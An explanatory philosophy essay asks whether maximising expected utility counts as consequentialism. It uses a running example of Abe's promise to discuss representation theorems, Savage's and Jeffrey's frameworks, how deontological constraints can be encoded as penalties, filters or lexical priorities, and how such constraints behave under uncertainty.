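# Formal consequentialism: is maximising expected utility over features of actions consequentialist?

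## What is expected-utility maximisation, and when is it consequentialist?

Expected-utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when she does not know what will result. She gives each possible outcome of an option a number, its utility, multiplies that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the products. The sum is the option's expected utility, and she should choose the option with the highest. Consequentialism is a family of ethical theories on which the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. The two are similar in that both rank an agent's options by what would come of them, but whether they are the same idea depends on what she assigns utility to. She may value health or money, which her acts bring about, but she may also value keeping her word, which is something she does.

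Suppose Abe has made a promise. If he keeps it, nobody's welfare changes. If he breaks it, he can spend his time on a venture that has a 50% chance of raising welfare by 20 and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

| | Venture would succeed (probability 0.5) | Venture would fail (probability 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Abe keeps the promise | 0 | 0 |
| Abe breaks the promise | 20 | 0 |

Keeping the promise has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0. Breaking it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10. If welfare is all that counts, Abe should break his promise.

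Now suppose that Abe also counts promise-breaking as bad in itself. Both figures in the bottom row fall, because he breaks his promise whether or not the venture succeeds. If they fall by more than 10, keeping the promise has the higher expected utility. Abe is still maximising expected utility, but it is much less clear that he is still choosing by consequences.

### States, acts, outcomes and utilities

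Decision theorists describe a choice like Abe's in terms of states, acts and outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines states as things outside the agent's control that influence the result, such as whether the venture would succeed. Acts are things the agent can do, and she prefers one act to another for what it leads to. Outcomes are the things she prefers for their own sake. So if Abe cares about keeping promises for its own sake, promise-keeping has to appear among the outcomes, even though in everyday speech it is an act.

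With these items in place, the expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o. The probabilities may be the agent's own degrees of belief, the degrees of belief that her evidence supports, or objective chances. The formula works with any of them.

It leaves the meaning of utility just as open. The classic utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, took utility to be pleasure or happiness, so for them a broken promise lowers an outcome's utility only if it makes someone less happy. Most decision theorists today use the word for a measure of preference, so one outcome has more utility for Abe than another if he prefers it. The philosopher John Broome takes utility to measure which outcome is objectively better. In *Duty and Doubt*,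 which attempts to build a decision theory for non-consequentialist ethics, Lazar takes it to measure how much normative support an outcome has. He thinks the word's association with utilitarianism gives opponents of that theory no reason to avoid it. On any of these later readings, Abe can give promise-breaking a negative value without misusing the term.

A utility function has to measure how far apart outcomes are, as well as rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on rational choice illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If "dry but burdened with an umbrella" has a utility of 5, "wet" 0 and "dry and unburdened" 10, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so taking it is better. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the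 umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it is better. The zero point and unit of the scale are still a matter of choice, as they are on a thermometer.

### What a representation theorem proves

The distances come from preferences between gambles. Frank Ramsey proposed the method in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944. They showed that an agent's preferences yield a utility function if they meet four conditions, or axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out in full:

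- **Completeness:** of any two options, the agent regards at least one as being at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if she regards B as at least as good as A, and C as at least as good as B, she regards C as at least as good as A.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in her ranking, there is some gamble between A and C that she regards as exactly as good as having B for certain.
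- **Independence:** if she regards B as at least as good as A, she regards any gamble that offers B as at least as good as the same gamble with A in B's place.

Abe's preferences show how the measurement works. Suppose he would most like to break the promise and see the venture succeed, would least like to break it and see the venture fail, and places keeping the promise in between. We assign the best of these a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. We then ask him how likely success would have to be for him to be indifferent between keeping the promise and breaking it. If he answers three chances in four, keeping the promise has a utility of 3/4, since 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4. The venture has only a one-in-two chance of success, so breaking the promise has an expected utility of 1/2, and he keeps it. If Abe cared only about welfare, he would rank keeping the promise no higher than breaking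 it and seeing the venture fail, so both would have a utility of 0.

The general result behind this procedure is a representation theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries built from them. An agent's preferences over the lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on the outcomes such that she weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The proof does not restrict what an outcome may be, so "Abe has broken his promise and gained nothing" can be an outcome, just as a sum of money can.

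This is a strong result about preferences, but it does not show that Abe calculates expected utilities before he acts. An encyclopedia article also entitled *Decision Theory* says that an agent who satisfies the axioms evaluates acts "as if she were aiming to maximize expected utility". The same article breaks the argument from representation theorems into three steps, in which its defenders lay down axioms, argue that they express requirements of rationality, and then prove the theorem. Only the last step is mathematics, so someone can accept the proof and still deny that rationality requires every axiom. Many philosophers, for example, doubt that a rational agent must be able to compare any two options.

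The theorem also does not show that the agent's preferences are good. The axioms require consistency, and, as Lazar remarks, a moral monster can be perfectly consistent. He also criticises decision theorists who regard preferences as the only psychological reality and utilities as constructed from them. On their view, one cannot cite the higher expected utility of keeping a promise as a reason for Abe to keep it, since it has the higher expected utility because he prefers it. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, go further and deny that the theorems can either characterise belief and desire or justify maximising expected utility.

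Even without going as far as Meacham and Weisberg, we can see that the figure of 3/4 records how strongly Abe prefers to keep his promise, but not why. He may think that broken promises make the world worse, or that he owes the other person what he promised, and either thought could produce the same figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory acknowledges the general point that expected-utility theory lacks the concepts to describe an agent's reasons for her preferences.

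### Savage's acts and Jeffrey's propositions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory covers lotteries whose probabilities are given. Two later theories cover the more common case where they are not, by deriving both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences. These two theories define an act differently, which matters a good deal for whether maximising expected utility is consequentialist.

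The statistician Leonard Savage published his theory in 1954, in *The Foundations of Statistics*. He starts from states of the world and consequences, and defines an act as a function from the one to the other: a complete list of which consequence follows in which state. The expected utility of an act f is

U(f) = Σ u(f(s)) · P(s),

where the sum runs over the states s. Breaking the promise is then the function that assigns "a gain of 20" to the state in which the venture would succeed and "no gain" to the state in which it would fail. There is nothing more to the act than that. If keeping the promise happened to offer the same gains in the same states, the two would be one and the same function, and Abe could not prefer either to the other. Sono (園, 2009), in *サヴェジ基礎論における「結果」の概念*, a short Japanese paper on Savage's concept of a consequence, describes how Savage detaches the consequence from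 the act that brings it about and handles it like the prize in a lottery.

Nida-Rümelin (2005), in *Entscheidungstheorie und Ethik*, thinks that a theory of this kind leaves out a sensible kind of agent. He imagines a person who can do u, v or w, which are certain to lead to states x, y and z respectively. She prefers x to y and y to z. But u is an act of theft, and she respects the commandment against stealing, so she prefers doing v to doing u. Her preferences are transitive both among states and among acts. Standard decision theory nonetheless has no place for her, because it identifies each act with the probabilities of its consequences, so preferring x to y would mean preferring u to v. Nida-Rümelin finds it unacceptable to rule her out by definition.

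Someone using Savage's theory can reply that the consequence of u is "x, reached by theft", which makes the woman's preferences consistent again. In the same way, the consequences of Abe's act can be "he broke his promise and gained 20" and "he broke his promise and gained nothing". *Going Algorithmic* quotes James Dreier's 1993 statement of this method, "that a promise has been broken is a bad consequence". Philosophers dispute how freely one may redescribe outcomes like this, but even if the redescription is fair, it creates a problem within Savage's theory, which requires the agent to have preferences over every function from states to consequences, including those that no act could match. For example, one function assigns "he broke his promise and gained 20" to the state in which the venture would succeed and "he kept his promise and gained nothing" to the state in which it would fail.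 No act available to Abe matches this function, because he has to decide about the promise before he knows which state he is in. The more detail about the act we include in consequences, the more of these impossible acts the theory contains. Dreier has argued that this matters less than it seems to, while Broome and others treat it as a real weakness.

Richard Jeffrey, a philosopher, avoided the difficulty in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by dropping the division between acts, states and consequences. In his theory the agent believes and desires propositions, that is, things that can be true or false. "It will rain" is a proposition, and so is "Abe breaks his promise". An act is just a proposition that the agent can make true. To find how desirable a proposition p is, one divides it into the various ways p₁, p₂ and so on in which it could be true, and takes the average of their desirabilities,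 weighted by how probable each is given p:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p).

"Abe breaks his promise" could be true in two ways, with the gain and without it. If only welfare matters to him, its desirability is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10, the same as in Savage's theory. The two formulas agree here because the venture's prospects are the same whatever Abe decides, but they can differ when an act is evidence about the state of the world. If Abe does care about the promise, both ways of breaking it are less desirable to him, and so is the act. We don't have to turn the act into a consequence first, because the proposition that he breaks his promise is already something he can value.

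The drawback of this freedom is that preferences determine beliefs less precisely in Jeffrey's theory than in Savage's. Under the representation theorem that the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved for Jeffrey's theory in 1966, one set of preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory suggests that this may be a main reason why economists, who like to infer beliefs from choices, have largely ignored the theory.

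Nida-Rümelin concludes that Savage's model makes consequentialism explicit and Jeffrey's does not. This is true of how the two theories are set up, but it is a weaker guide to whether the people they describe are consequentialists. A utilitarian can state her view in Jeffrey's terms by valuing only propositions about happiness. Someone committed to honesty can also state his view in Savage's terms if he includes his own honesty in the consequences.

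### Three meanings of "consequentialist"

Philosophers use "consequentialism" for a family of views descended from classic utilitarianism, but they disagree about which of its features a view must keep. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* reports no agreement on which theories qualify. Three uses of the word are relevant to Abe.

On the strictest definition of consequentialism, only an act's narrow outcome matters, which is what the act causes, leaving out the act itself. The act's circumstances, its intrinsic nature and anything that happened before it matter only where they alter its effects. By this standard Abe is not a consequentialist once he puts a negative value on promise-breaking, because he made the promise in the past and breaking it is part of what kind of act it is.

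A consequentialist of this strict kind can still object to breaking promises. She may hold that false beliefs are bad in themselves, and one effect of breaking a promise is to make false a belief that the promiser set out to create. But if the person to whom Abe made the promise has since died, that person no longer has a belief Abe could make false, so the badness of false beliefs gives him no reason to keep his word. If Abe still counts the breach against the act, he is valuing the act itself and not only its effects.

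Other philosophers call a theory consequentialist if it ranks acts by their outcomes, whatever those outcomes contain. Portmore, in *Consequentialism*, takes this to be the defining feature, with an act's moral status rising as its outcome ranks higher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, it is now standard to read "outcome" broadly, to include everything that would be the case if the agent did the act. If Abe breaks his promise, the broad outcome includes the fact that he broke it, and why. Even *Deontology*, an essay defending the opposing view, allows that the best state of affairs "may include the act itself". Consequentialism as such is not committed to any particular theory of what is good, as *Consequentialism* (2020) points out, so a consequentialist can count kept promises as good.

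Abe's valuation can therefore count as consequentialist on this broader use, depending on how he ranks other people's promises against his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentializing describes a different Abe, who can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. If every broken promise is equally bad from everybody's point of view, two are worse than one and he should break his. According to ordinary moral opinion, he should not. To agree with that opinion, Abe has to rank the outcome in which he breaks a promise below the one in which two other people break theirs, while a bystander may rank them the other way round. Some philosophers, including Philip Pettit and Frances Howard-Snyder, call a theory consequentialist only if its ranking is the same for everyone. Others, including Broome and Jonathan Bennett, allow the ranking to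 vary from agent to agent, so on their usage an Abe who gives his own promises this special weight may still be a consequentialist.

The last use concerns explanation. The same entry defines act-consequentialism as the view that an act is right, ultimately, because no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Its example is a believer who holds that lying is wrong because God forbids it. One can construct a second theory that forbids the same acts by ranking every outcome in which the agent breaks one of the Ten Commandments below every outcome in which she breaks none. Only this second theory is consequentialist in the explanatory sense, since it explains the wrongness of lying by its lower-ranked outcome rather than by God's will.

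We can't tell from Abe's utility function which kind of theory he holds. He may think that one more broken promise makes the world worse, and that this is why he should keep his. Or he may think that he should keep his promise because he made it, and rank the broken promise low because breaking it would be wrong. He would name the same odds in either case if asked about the venture.

### Formal and substantive consequentialism

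These uses tend to conflate two claims. *Formal consequentialism* is the descriptive claim that an agent's choices can be represented as maximising expected utility, whatever the utility is attached to. *Substantive consequentialism* is the normative claim that an act should be chosen because its outcome ranks highest, on a ranking that does not presuppose which acts are right. This last condition excludes a ranking that merely restates a list of right and wrong acts.

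"Formal consequentialism" is not a settled term, and philosophers who discuss related ideas use other words. S. A. Schroeder, in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, would rather call theories built on a ranking of outcomes "teleological", but keeps "consequentialist" because the literature does. Dreier defends the Extensional Equivalence Thesis, that every plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. Unlike the formal claim, which compares an agent's choices with a piece of mathematics, his thesis compares moral theories with one another.

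One can hold either claim without the other. Nida-Rümelin accepts only the formal one. He maintains that a rational person maximises subjective value and may follow moral rules, and that consequentialism is false both as ethics and as a theory of rationality. On his view, the value function expresses the coherence of the person's preferences and does not commit her to optimising consequences.

*Consequentialism*, a short community wiki article by Bloom and Dixon-Luinenburg, notes that a person can also judge acts by their consequences while violating the axioms that a utility function requires. Some consequentialists do so on principle, because they hold that certain goods, perhaps friendship and knowledge, cannot be compared in value. Someone who believes this may care only about the effects of what she does, yet when she must choose between a gain in friendship and a gain in knowledge,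 she will regard neither as at least as good as the other. Her preferences violate Completeness, so no standard utility function represents them.

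## How can a constraint be written into a utility function?

Abe will pass up an expected gain of 10 if his utility function subtracts more than 10 for breaking a promise. He then weighs a broken promise as he would weigh lost money. Most people think a promise binds more strictly than this, since they think Abe should keep his promise even if breaking it would prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. *Consequentializing Constraints* (Portmore 2021) defines a constraint along these lines. A moral view contains a constraint against a type of act if it forbids an agent to do an act of that type even to prevent two or more other people from each doing a morally comparable one.

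The word "comparable" is needed because without it utilitarianism would also contain a constraint. Utilitarianism forbids you to fail to maximise utility even if your failure would stop two other people from failing. But your act is then a failure only if it loses more utility than their two failures combined, so the acts are not comparable.

### The Footian Procedure

There is a general recipe for turning a theory's verdicts into a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consequentializing calls it the Footian Procedure, a name that refers to the philosopher Philippa Foot. It has four steps:

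1. Find the feature that makes acts right according to the target theory. For Abe's theory, let this be that the agent keeps his own promises.
2. Describe the outcome of each option broadly, so that it includes the act itself and who did it.
3. Rank the outcome of every permissible act above the outcome of every impermissible alternative.
4. If the theory treats some acts as morally better than others, rank their outcomes higher, and by as much as the theory treats the acts as better.

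An agent who then chooses an outcome that no available alternative outranks will do what the target theory permits. This is guaranteed whenever the ranking can be built, because we build it from the theory's verdicts. Critics who call this a gimmick are questioning what the ranking explains, and it can reproduce the verdicts even if they are right.

Since the venture's result is uncertain, Abe's utility function has to represent the size of the differences between outcomes as well as their order. For a constraint, the difference we need is the size of the penalty, which we can work out from the target theory's verdicts about a range of cases. If the theory forbids Abe to break a promise for any gain below 30 and requires him to break it for any gain above 30, the penalty is 30.

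### Whose broken promises carry the penalty?

Now let Abe's choice affect whether Bert and Carl keep their promises. If he breaks his, he gains 10 in expectation and they keep theirs. If he keeps his, he gains nothing and they both break theirs.

| | Welfare alone | Penalty of 30 for anyone's breach | Penalty of 30 for Abe's breaches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abe keeps his promise, Bert and Carl break theirs | 0 | 0 − 60 = −60 | 0 |
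| Abe breaks his promise, Bert and Carl keep theirs | 10 | 10 − 30 = −20 | 10 − 30 = −20 |

If the utility function penalises anyone's breach, breaking the promise scores 40 more than keeping it. A heavier penalty widens the gap. If the penalty is p, keeping scores −2p and breaking scores 10 − p, so breaking leads by 10 + p. With a penalty of 1,000, it leads by 1,010. Abe would keep his promise only if p were below −10, which would mean that he welcomed broken promises.

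Under a neutral penalty, which is the same for everybody's breaches, Abe should minimise breaches, and he can do that by committing one. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called the corresponding view of rights a "utilitarianism of rights". Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, illustrates it with someone who must either kill one innocent person or let somebody else kill two. To minimise violations, she should kill the one.

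If only Abe's own breaches are penalised, keeping the promise scores 0 and breaking it scores −20, so he keeps it. Any penalty above 10 would have the same result. His ranking is now agent-relative, because Bert, using the same rule, would subtract 30 for his own breach and nothing for Abe's. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced rankings of this kind. In 1982 he argued that a consequentialist can count the violation of a right as bad in itself, and in 1983 he defended "evaluator-relative" rankings, in which the order of outcomes may depend on who ranks them.

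Abe can also care about other people's promises and still keep his own. Suppose he subtracts 5 for each promise that someone else breaks and 30 for breaking his own. Keeping his word then scores −10 and breaking it still scores −20, so he keeps it. In general, if he subtracts w for each of the two promises that others break, he must subtract more than 10 + 2w for breaking his own if he is to keep it.

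It is less obvious why Abe should count his own breaches so heavily. The usual answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives, is that people have a special responsibility for their own actions, so Abe should blame himself more for breaking one promise than for letting two other people break theirs. Schuessler (2020), in *Why deontologists should reject agent-relative value and embrace agent-relative accountability*, worries that agent-relative value makes Abe look preoccupied with his own moral purity. Schuessler prefers the view that truthfulness is equally valuable whoever is truthful, but that each agent has her own moral account. Other people's lies do not go on her account if she could have stopped them only by lying.

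Schuessler's proposal changes what the numbers in the right-hand column mean more than it changes the numbers themselves. They can represent what Abe is accountable for, whether or not his broken promise is a worse event than Bert's.

### Present and future breaches

In a variant without Bert and Carl, the danger comes from Abe himself. He has promised to spend today helping a friend. If he works on the venture instead, he gains 10 in expectation and will be able to repay two loans when they fall due. If he helps the friend, he will default on both loans and so break two later promises.

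All three breaches are now Abe's own, so the agent-relative penalty gives the same result as the neutral one did. Keeping today's promise scores −60 and breaking it scores −20.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the theory we want to reproduce. Portmore's definition of a constraint mentions only breaches by other people, so a theory could contain a constraint and still let Abe break one promise to avoid breaking two. Nozick's stricter view forbids a breach even when it would minimise one's own breaches. To reproduce Nozick's view, we have to attach the penalty to the present act alone. Keeping today's promise then scores 0 and breaking it scores −20, so Abe helps his friend.

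This makes the ranking time-relative as well as agent-relative. The history in which Abe keeps today's promise and later defaults on both loans carries no penalty today. On the day the first loan falls due, the same history carries a penalty of 30, because defaulting is then the present act. The penalty changes even though Abe has not learned anything or changed his principles in between.

In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Schroeder considers a constraint that forbids lying even to prevent many future lies. To match this constraint, a theory of value must count my lying now as many times worse than other people's lies or my own lies next year. He quotes Woodard's complaint that such claims about value, taken by themselves, "would be very hard to believe". This is a serious complaint against anyone who offers the ranking as an account of what is good. It has less force against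 someone who only wants to represent Abe's choices, because she can penalise the present act without believing that today's broken promise is a worse event than tomorrow's.

Appealing to responsibility does not settle the matter either, because Abe is responsible for his defaults as well as for letting down his friend. Schuessler treats such trade-offs within one person's life as a separate objection that he has to answer.

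### Penalties and side constraints

A large enough gain can outweigh a finite penalty. If the venture's expected gain rises from 10 to 40, breaking the promise scores 40 − 30 = 10, and Abe should break it. Other people's breaches can also outweigh the penalty. Suppose the venture again offers 10, and Abe subtracts 5 for each promise someone else breaks and 30 for breaking his own. Breaking his promise then scores 10 − 30 = −20. He should keep it if doing so leads three other people to break theirs, which scores −15, but not if it leads five to do so, which scores −25.

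Many people think that one should break a promise to meet a friend if a stranger needs an ambulance, and a finite penalty represents their view well. But for someone who regards a constraint as absolute, no finite penalty is large enough, because we can always imagine a gain that exceeds it.

One remedy is to make the penalty infinite. Schroeder describes an absolute constraint against lying this way, with each agent assigning infinite disvalue to her own lies. But adding any finite value to minus infinity still gives minus infinity. Breaking a promise in order to save a life and breaking it out of laziness would therefore have the same utility, and Abe would have no reason to prefer the first.

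A better method is to give the constraint a "lexically prior" weight, as Dreier calls it in a passage that Brown quotes. We give each option a pair of numbers, one for breaches and one for welfare. Keeping the promise gets (0, 0) and breaking it gets (−1, 10). Abe compares the breaches first, so no gain in welfare can make up for a breach. When options have equally many breaches, he can still choose the one that does the most good. Both methods run into trouble when an act has only a small chance of breaching the constraint.

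Nozick instead places the constraint outside the utility function, as a side constraint that limits the options among which an agent may pursue her aims. We can model this as a filter. Abe first rules out every option that involves breaking a promise, then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected utility. The venture's gain plays no part in that choice, because he has already ruled the venture out.

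According to Portmore, a penalty makes not breaking the promise one of Abe's ends, which his other ends could in principle outweigh. A side constraint instead forbids Abe to break the promise for the sake of any end, so he can know, before working out what his ends should be, that he must not break it. Nozick justified side constraints by the Kantian principle that people may not be sacrificed for the ends of others without their consent. Portmore connects this principle with Kant's distinction between price and dignity: we may exchange a thing with a price for something of equal worth, but not a being with dignity.

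Portmore shows that filters, like finite penalties, can express rules with exceptions, because a filter can be as specific as we like. It might remove only killings of innocent people that produce less than 1,000 units of good. Abe's filter could remove only breaches that gain less than 30 over keeping the promise. In his choice between the friend and the venture, this filter would agree with a penalty of 30 except at a gain of exactly 30, where the penalty produces a tie.

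So we may not be able to tell from verdicts in ordinary cases whether someone uses a penalty or a filter. The two differ when every option breaches the constraint. A penalty still ranks the options, so Abe can choose the least bad one, whereas an absolute filter removes them all and leaves him nothing to maximise over. Portmore allows that a defender of side constraints might accept something similar for catastrophes, and hold that morality gives no guidance in them.

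### How general is the construction?

Oddie and Milne (1991) argued in *Act and value* that every moral theory can be represented as one that maximises expected value. As Peterson (2008) sets out in *The Asymmetry Argument*, they assume that a moral theory sorts acts into finitely many categories, such as "forbidden" and "permissible". Their theorem is that, for any such theory, if the axioms of expected utility hold for all consequences, there is a second theory that puts acts in the same order and on which an act's value is the objective expected utility of its consequences.

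Peterson objects that the condition about the axioms requires assigning a real number to the value of every consequence, which many non-consequentialists would refuse to do. Any two real numbers can be compared, but some people think that violating a brother's rights is neither better nor worse than violating a sister's, nor exactly as bad. Real numbers also lie a finite distance apart, but Nozick, as Peterson reads him, regards violating a right as infinitely worse than respecting it.

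Peterson thinks these theories can still be represented. He points out that in 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped the axiom that excludes infinite differences, strengthened Independence, and obtained vectors in place of von Neumann and Morgenstern's single numbers. Abe's pairs are a simple case of this. Peterson's own proposal derives a scale from the probability that each act has the highest moral status among the options. This is a fair defence of the view that one can represent non-consequentialist theories mathematically, but both methods weaken the claim that followers of these theories maximise expected utility in the ordinary sense.

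Brown argues that some theories resist even a bare ranking of outcomes. He defines consequentialism as the view that there is exactly one complete ranking of possible worlds such that an act is right if and only if no available alternative leads to a better one. He then proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality:** if two agents had the same worlds to choose from, the same choices would be right for both.
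- **No moral dilemmas:** in every situation, at least one option is right.
- **Dominance:** if x is right and y is wrong in one situation, y is never right in any situation where x is available.

Abe's theory fails agent neutrality, since Abe and Bert should choose differently between a world in which Abe breaks a promise and one in which Bert does. One could reply by ranking pairs of a world and a person, so that "this world, as Abe" and "this world, as Bert" are ranked separately. Brown answers that many different rankings would then fit, because nobody has to choose between being Abe in one world and Bert in another. He infers that there is no single thing, the good, that everyone should maximise. He may be right, but we can still construct a utility function for Abe, because it only has to rank the outcomes that Abe can choose.

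Dilemmas are a greater obstacle. Suppose Abe has promised to spend the same evening with each of three friends who live in different towns, and his moral theory holds that breaking a promise is always wrong. Every option open to him is then wrong. No complete ranking of finitely many outcomes can reproduce this verdict, because at least one outcome must be ranked highest, and maximising permits any act that leads to such an outcome. With a penalty of 30 for each broken promise, visiting one friend breaks two promises and scores −60, while staying at home breaks all three and scores −90, so Abe is permitted to visit any of the three.

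*A Royal Road to Consequentialism?* (Peterson 2010) maintains that all moral theories can be consequentialized. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peterson replies there that the ranking can be circular. Visiting the first friend outranks visiting the second, which outranks visiting the third, which outranks visiting the first. If staying at home ranks below all three, every option has an alternative that outranks it, so every option is wrong.

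This reproduces the verdict, but no utility function can represent the resulting ranking. If a higher rank meant a higher utility, the utility of visiting the first friend would have to be greater than itself. The only apparent reason to rank visiting the first friend above visiting the second is to complete the circle.

Peterson also suggests that the outcomes are incomparable, so that none is at least as good as all the rest. Brown replies that a consequentialist must permit any act unless some alternative is better. Suppose I promise to show you one of the most impressive sights in Britain and take you to Salisbury Cathedral. You can complain if some other sight is more impressive, but not if Stonehenge and the cathedral cannot be compared. If Brown is right, Abe is free to choose among his friends when the outcomes are incomparable, so he faces no dilemma.

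In *In Defense of Consequentializing*, Dreier concedes that consequentialism cannot accommodate such dilemmas, but denies that any plausible theory contains them. His thesis was always limited to plausible theories, and Brown also finds moral dilemmas implausible. The reply protects the thesis, but makes it depend on a moral judgement that an absolutist would reject, so it is no longer a claim about mathematical form alone.

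*Deontic Cycling and the Structure of Commonsense Morality* (2012) argues that almost any recognisable version of commonsense morality also produces circles, in which one has stronger reason to do B than A, C than B, and A than C. The Footian Procedure would copy such a circle into the ranking of outcomes. If the argument is sound, commonsense morality faces the same obstacle as absolutism, and one must give up either part of commonsense morality or the principle that reasons cannot run in a circle.

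### Permissions and dual rankings

Ordinary morality also permits people to choose the worse of two options. Suppose you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild headache. Taking the aspirin yourself would relieve more pain, but you may give it to the stranger.

A single utility function makes both acts permissible only if it gives them equal utility. But if your headache were slightly worse, taking the aspirin would have the higher utility and giving it away would be wrong, even though you would still be free to do either.

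One solution, Theodore Sider's self/other utilitarianism, ranks outcomes both by everyone's welfare and by the welfare of everyone except the agent. An act is wrong only if some alternative ranks higher on both. If the agent would benefit more from an aspirin than anyone else would, taking it is best for everyone together and giving it away is best for others, so both are permissible.

Sider's theory lets people sacrifice themselves but not favour themselves. Suppose you own two painkillers and need both to relieve your pain, while two strangers with equally bad pain need one each. Giving the strangers the painkillers is better on both rankings, so the theory requires it. To let you keep them, Portmore constructs a theory he calls Schefflerian utilitarianism, which replaces the ranking by everyone's welfare with one that counts the agent's own welfare ten times. If relieving one person's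 pain is worth 1, the options score as follows.

| | Everyone's welfare | Agent's welfare counted ten times | Welfare of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both tablets | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Give one to each stranger | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Taking the tablets is now best on one of the theory's two rankings and giving them away is best on the other, so you may do either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes that the factor of ten is arbitrary and that adding a second ranking just to get the right answers seems ad hoc, but it still classifies the theory as a form of act-consequentialism.

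Brown shows why two rankings like Sider's do not reduce to one. Let i be the agent and j the only other person, with welfare as follows.

| World | i | j |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 1 |
| w₂ | 0 | 1 |
| w₃ | 1 | 0 |

If all three worlds are available, self/other utilitarianism permits w₁ and w₂ but forbids w₃, because w₁ is better than w₃ both for everyone together and for j. If only w₂ and w₃ are available, it permits both, since they are equal in total welfare. No single ranking can yield both verdicts, because it would have to place w₂ above w₃ for the first and level with w₃ for the second.

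Theories that require us only to do well enough, rather than as well as we can, fail dominance in the same way. Brown considers one that permits any act achieving at least 80% of the greatest welfare available. If the options yield 120, 100 and 80, it permits the first two and forbids the third. If the option worth 120 is replaced with one worth 60, it permits the options worth 100 and 80.

Someone who follows one of these theories may still, on each occasion, pick an act that maximises some utility function. But no single utility function has its maxima at exactly the acts the theory permits.

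## What happens to the constraint under uncertainty?

Up to now Abe has known whether he would be breaking his promise. People often don't know this. Suppose he has promised to help his friend this afternoon, and could spend the morning in another town working on the venture, for an expected gain of 10. He will get back in time unless his train breaks down, in which case he will break his promise. If p is the probability of a breakdown and the penalty for a breach is 30, going has an expected utility of

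10 − 30p,

and staying at home has an expected utility of 0. He should go if p is below one third. At a risk of 20% going scores 4, and at a risk of 50% it scores −5.

We set the penalty using Abe's verdicts on actions that were certain to breach the constraint, without asking him about trains. But the formula also determines when he may risk a breach. For a gain of g, he may run a risk of up to g/30, so even a gain of 1 justifies a risk of one in thirty.

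### Does the constraint commit Abe to this trade?

Suppose Abe disagrees. He would still break a promise for a gain above 30, but for a gain of 10 he will not run a risk above 5%. This is consistent with his views on cases where he would be certain to break the promise. We could try to represent him by dropping the assumption that the utility of a gain is proportional to its size. His two limits then imply that the penalty equals the utility of a gain of 30, and that a gain of 10 has one twentieth of that utility. But then, when no promise is at stake, Abe has to prefer a 10% chance of gaining 30 to a certain gain of 10, because the gamble has twice the utility. He may well think that preference foolish. A fixed penalty links his attitude to risking a promise to his attitude to risking welfare, and he can hold the constraint without accepting that link.

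In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) criticises what he calls the multiplicative model, on which whether an act is right, given the agent's information, depends on the product of probabilities and values. He argues that deontologists, who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, have no reason to multiply probabilities by values at all.

He agrees that risk matters. In his example, a driver wants to take a short cut across farmland where children play, but cannot see them from his truck. If it is wrong to drive there in term time, it can't become permissible in the holidays, when more children are about. If the driver is carrying food to a famine and the children are almost certainly elsewhere, he may even have a duty to take the short cut. These judgements show that a higher risk of harm never makes an act easier to justify, but not that twice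 the risk counts twice as much.

A consequentialist has a reason to multiply values by probabilities, since she wants as much of some value as possible. But someone who thinks lying is wrong because it expresses disrespect isn't trying to minimise a quantity of disrespect. It is a further moral question whether a 10% risk of telling a falsehood is disrespectful at all, let alone a tenth as disrespectful as a lie.

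### Infinite penalties and continuity

Someone who regards the constraint as absolute will not accept any amount of good in exchange for a breach, so an infinite penalty seemed to suit her when she knew what her acts would do. Under uncertainty, that penalty forbids far too much. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinite, so going to the other town has an expected utility of minus infinity even if the train breaks down only once in a million journeys. Any alternative with no risk of a breach is better, however little good it does.

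In practice every alternative carries some risk, since Abe could also fall ill at home. All his options then have an expected utility of minus infinity, and since none beats another, maximising permits him to choose any of them. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor who must choose between three drugs for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but one has a 20% risk of killing the patient, another a 1% risk and the third a minute risk. The doctor should obviously give the safest, but if a death has infinite disutility, all three drugs have the same expected utility.

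Infinite values also fail when an option could turn out either infinitely well or infinitely badly. Tarsney (2019) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that such an option cannot be compared with anything. If Abe also attached infinite value to saving a life, he could not evaluate an act that might save a life but might also break a promise.

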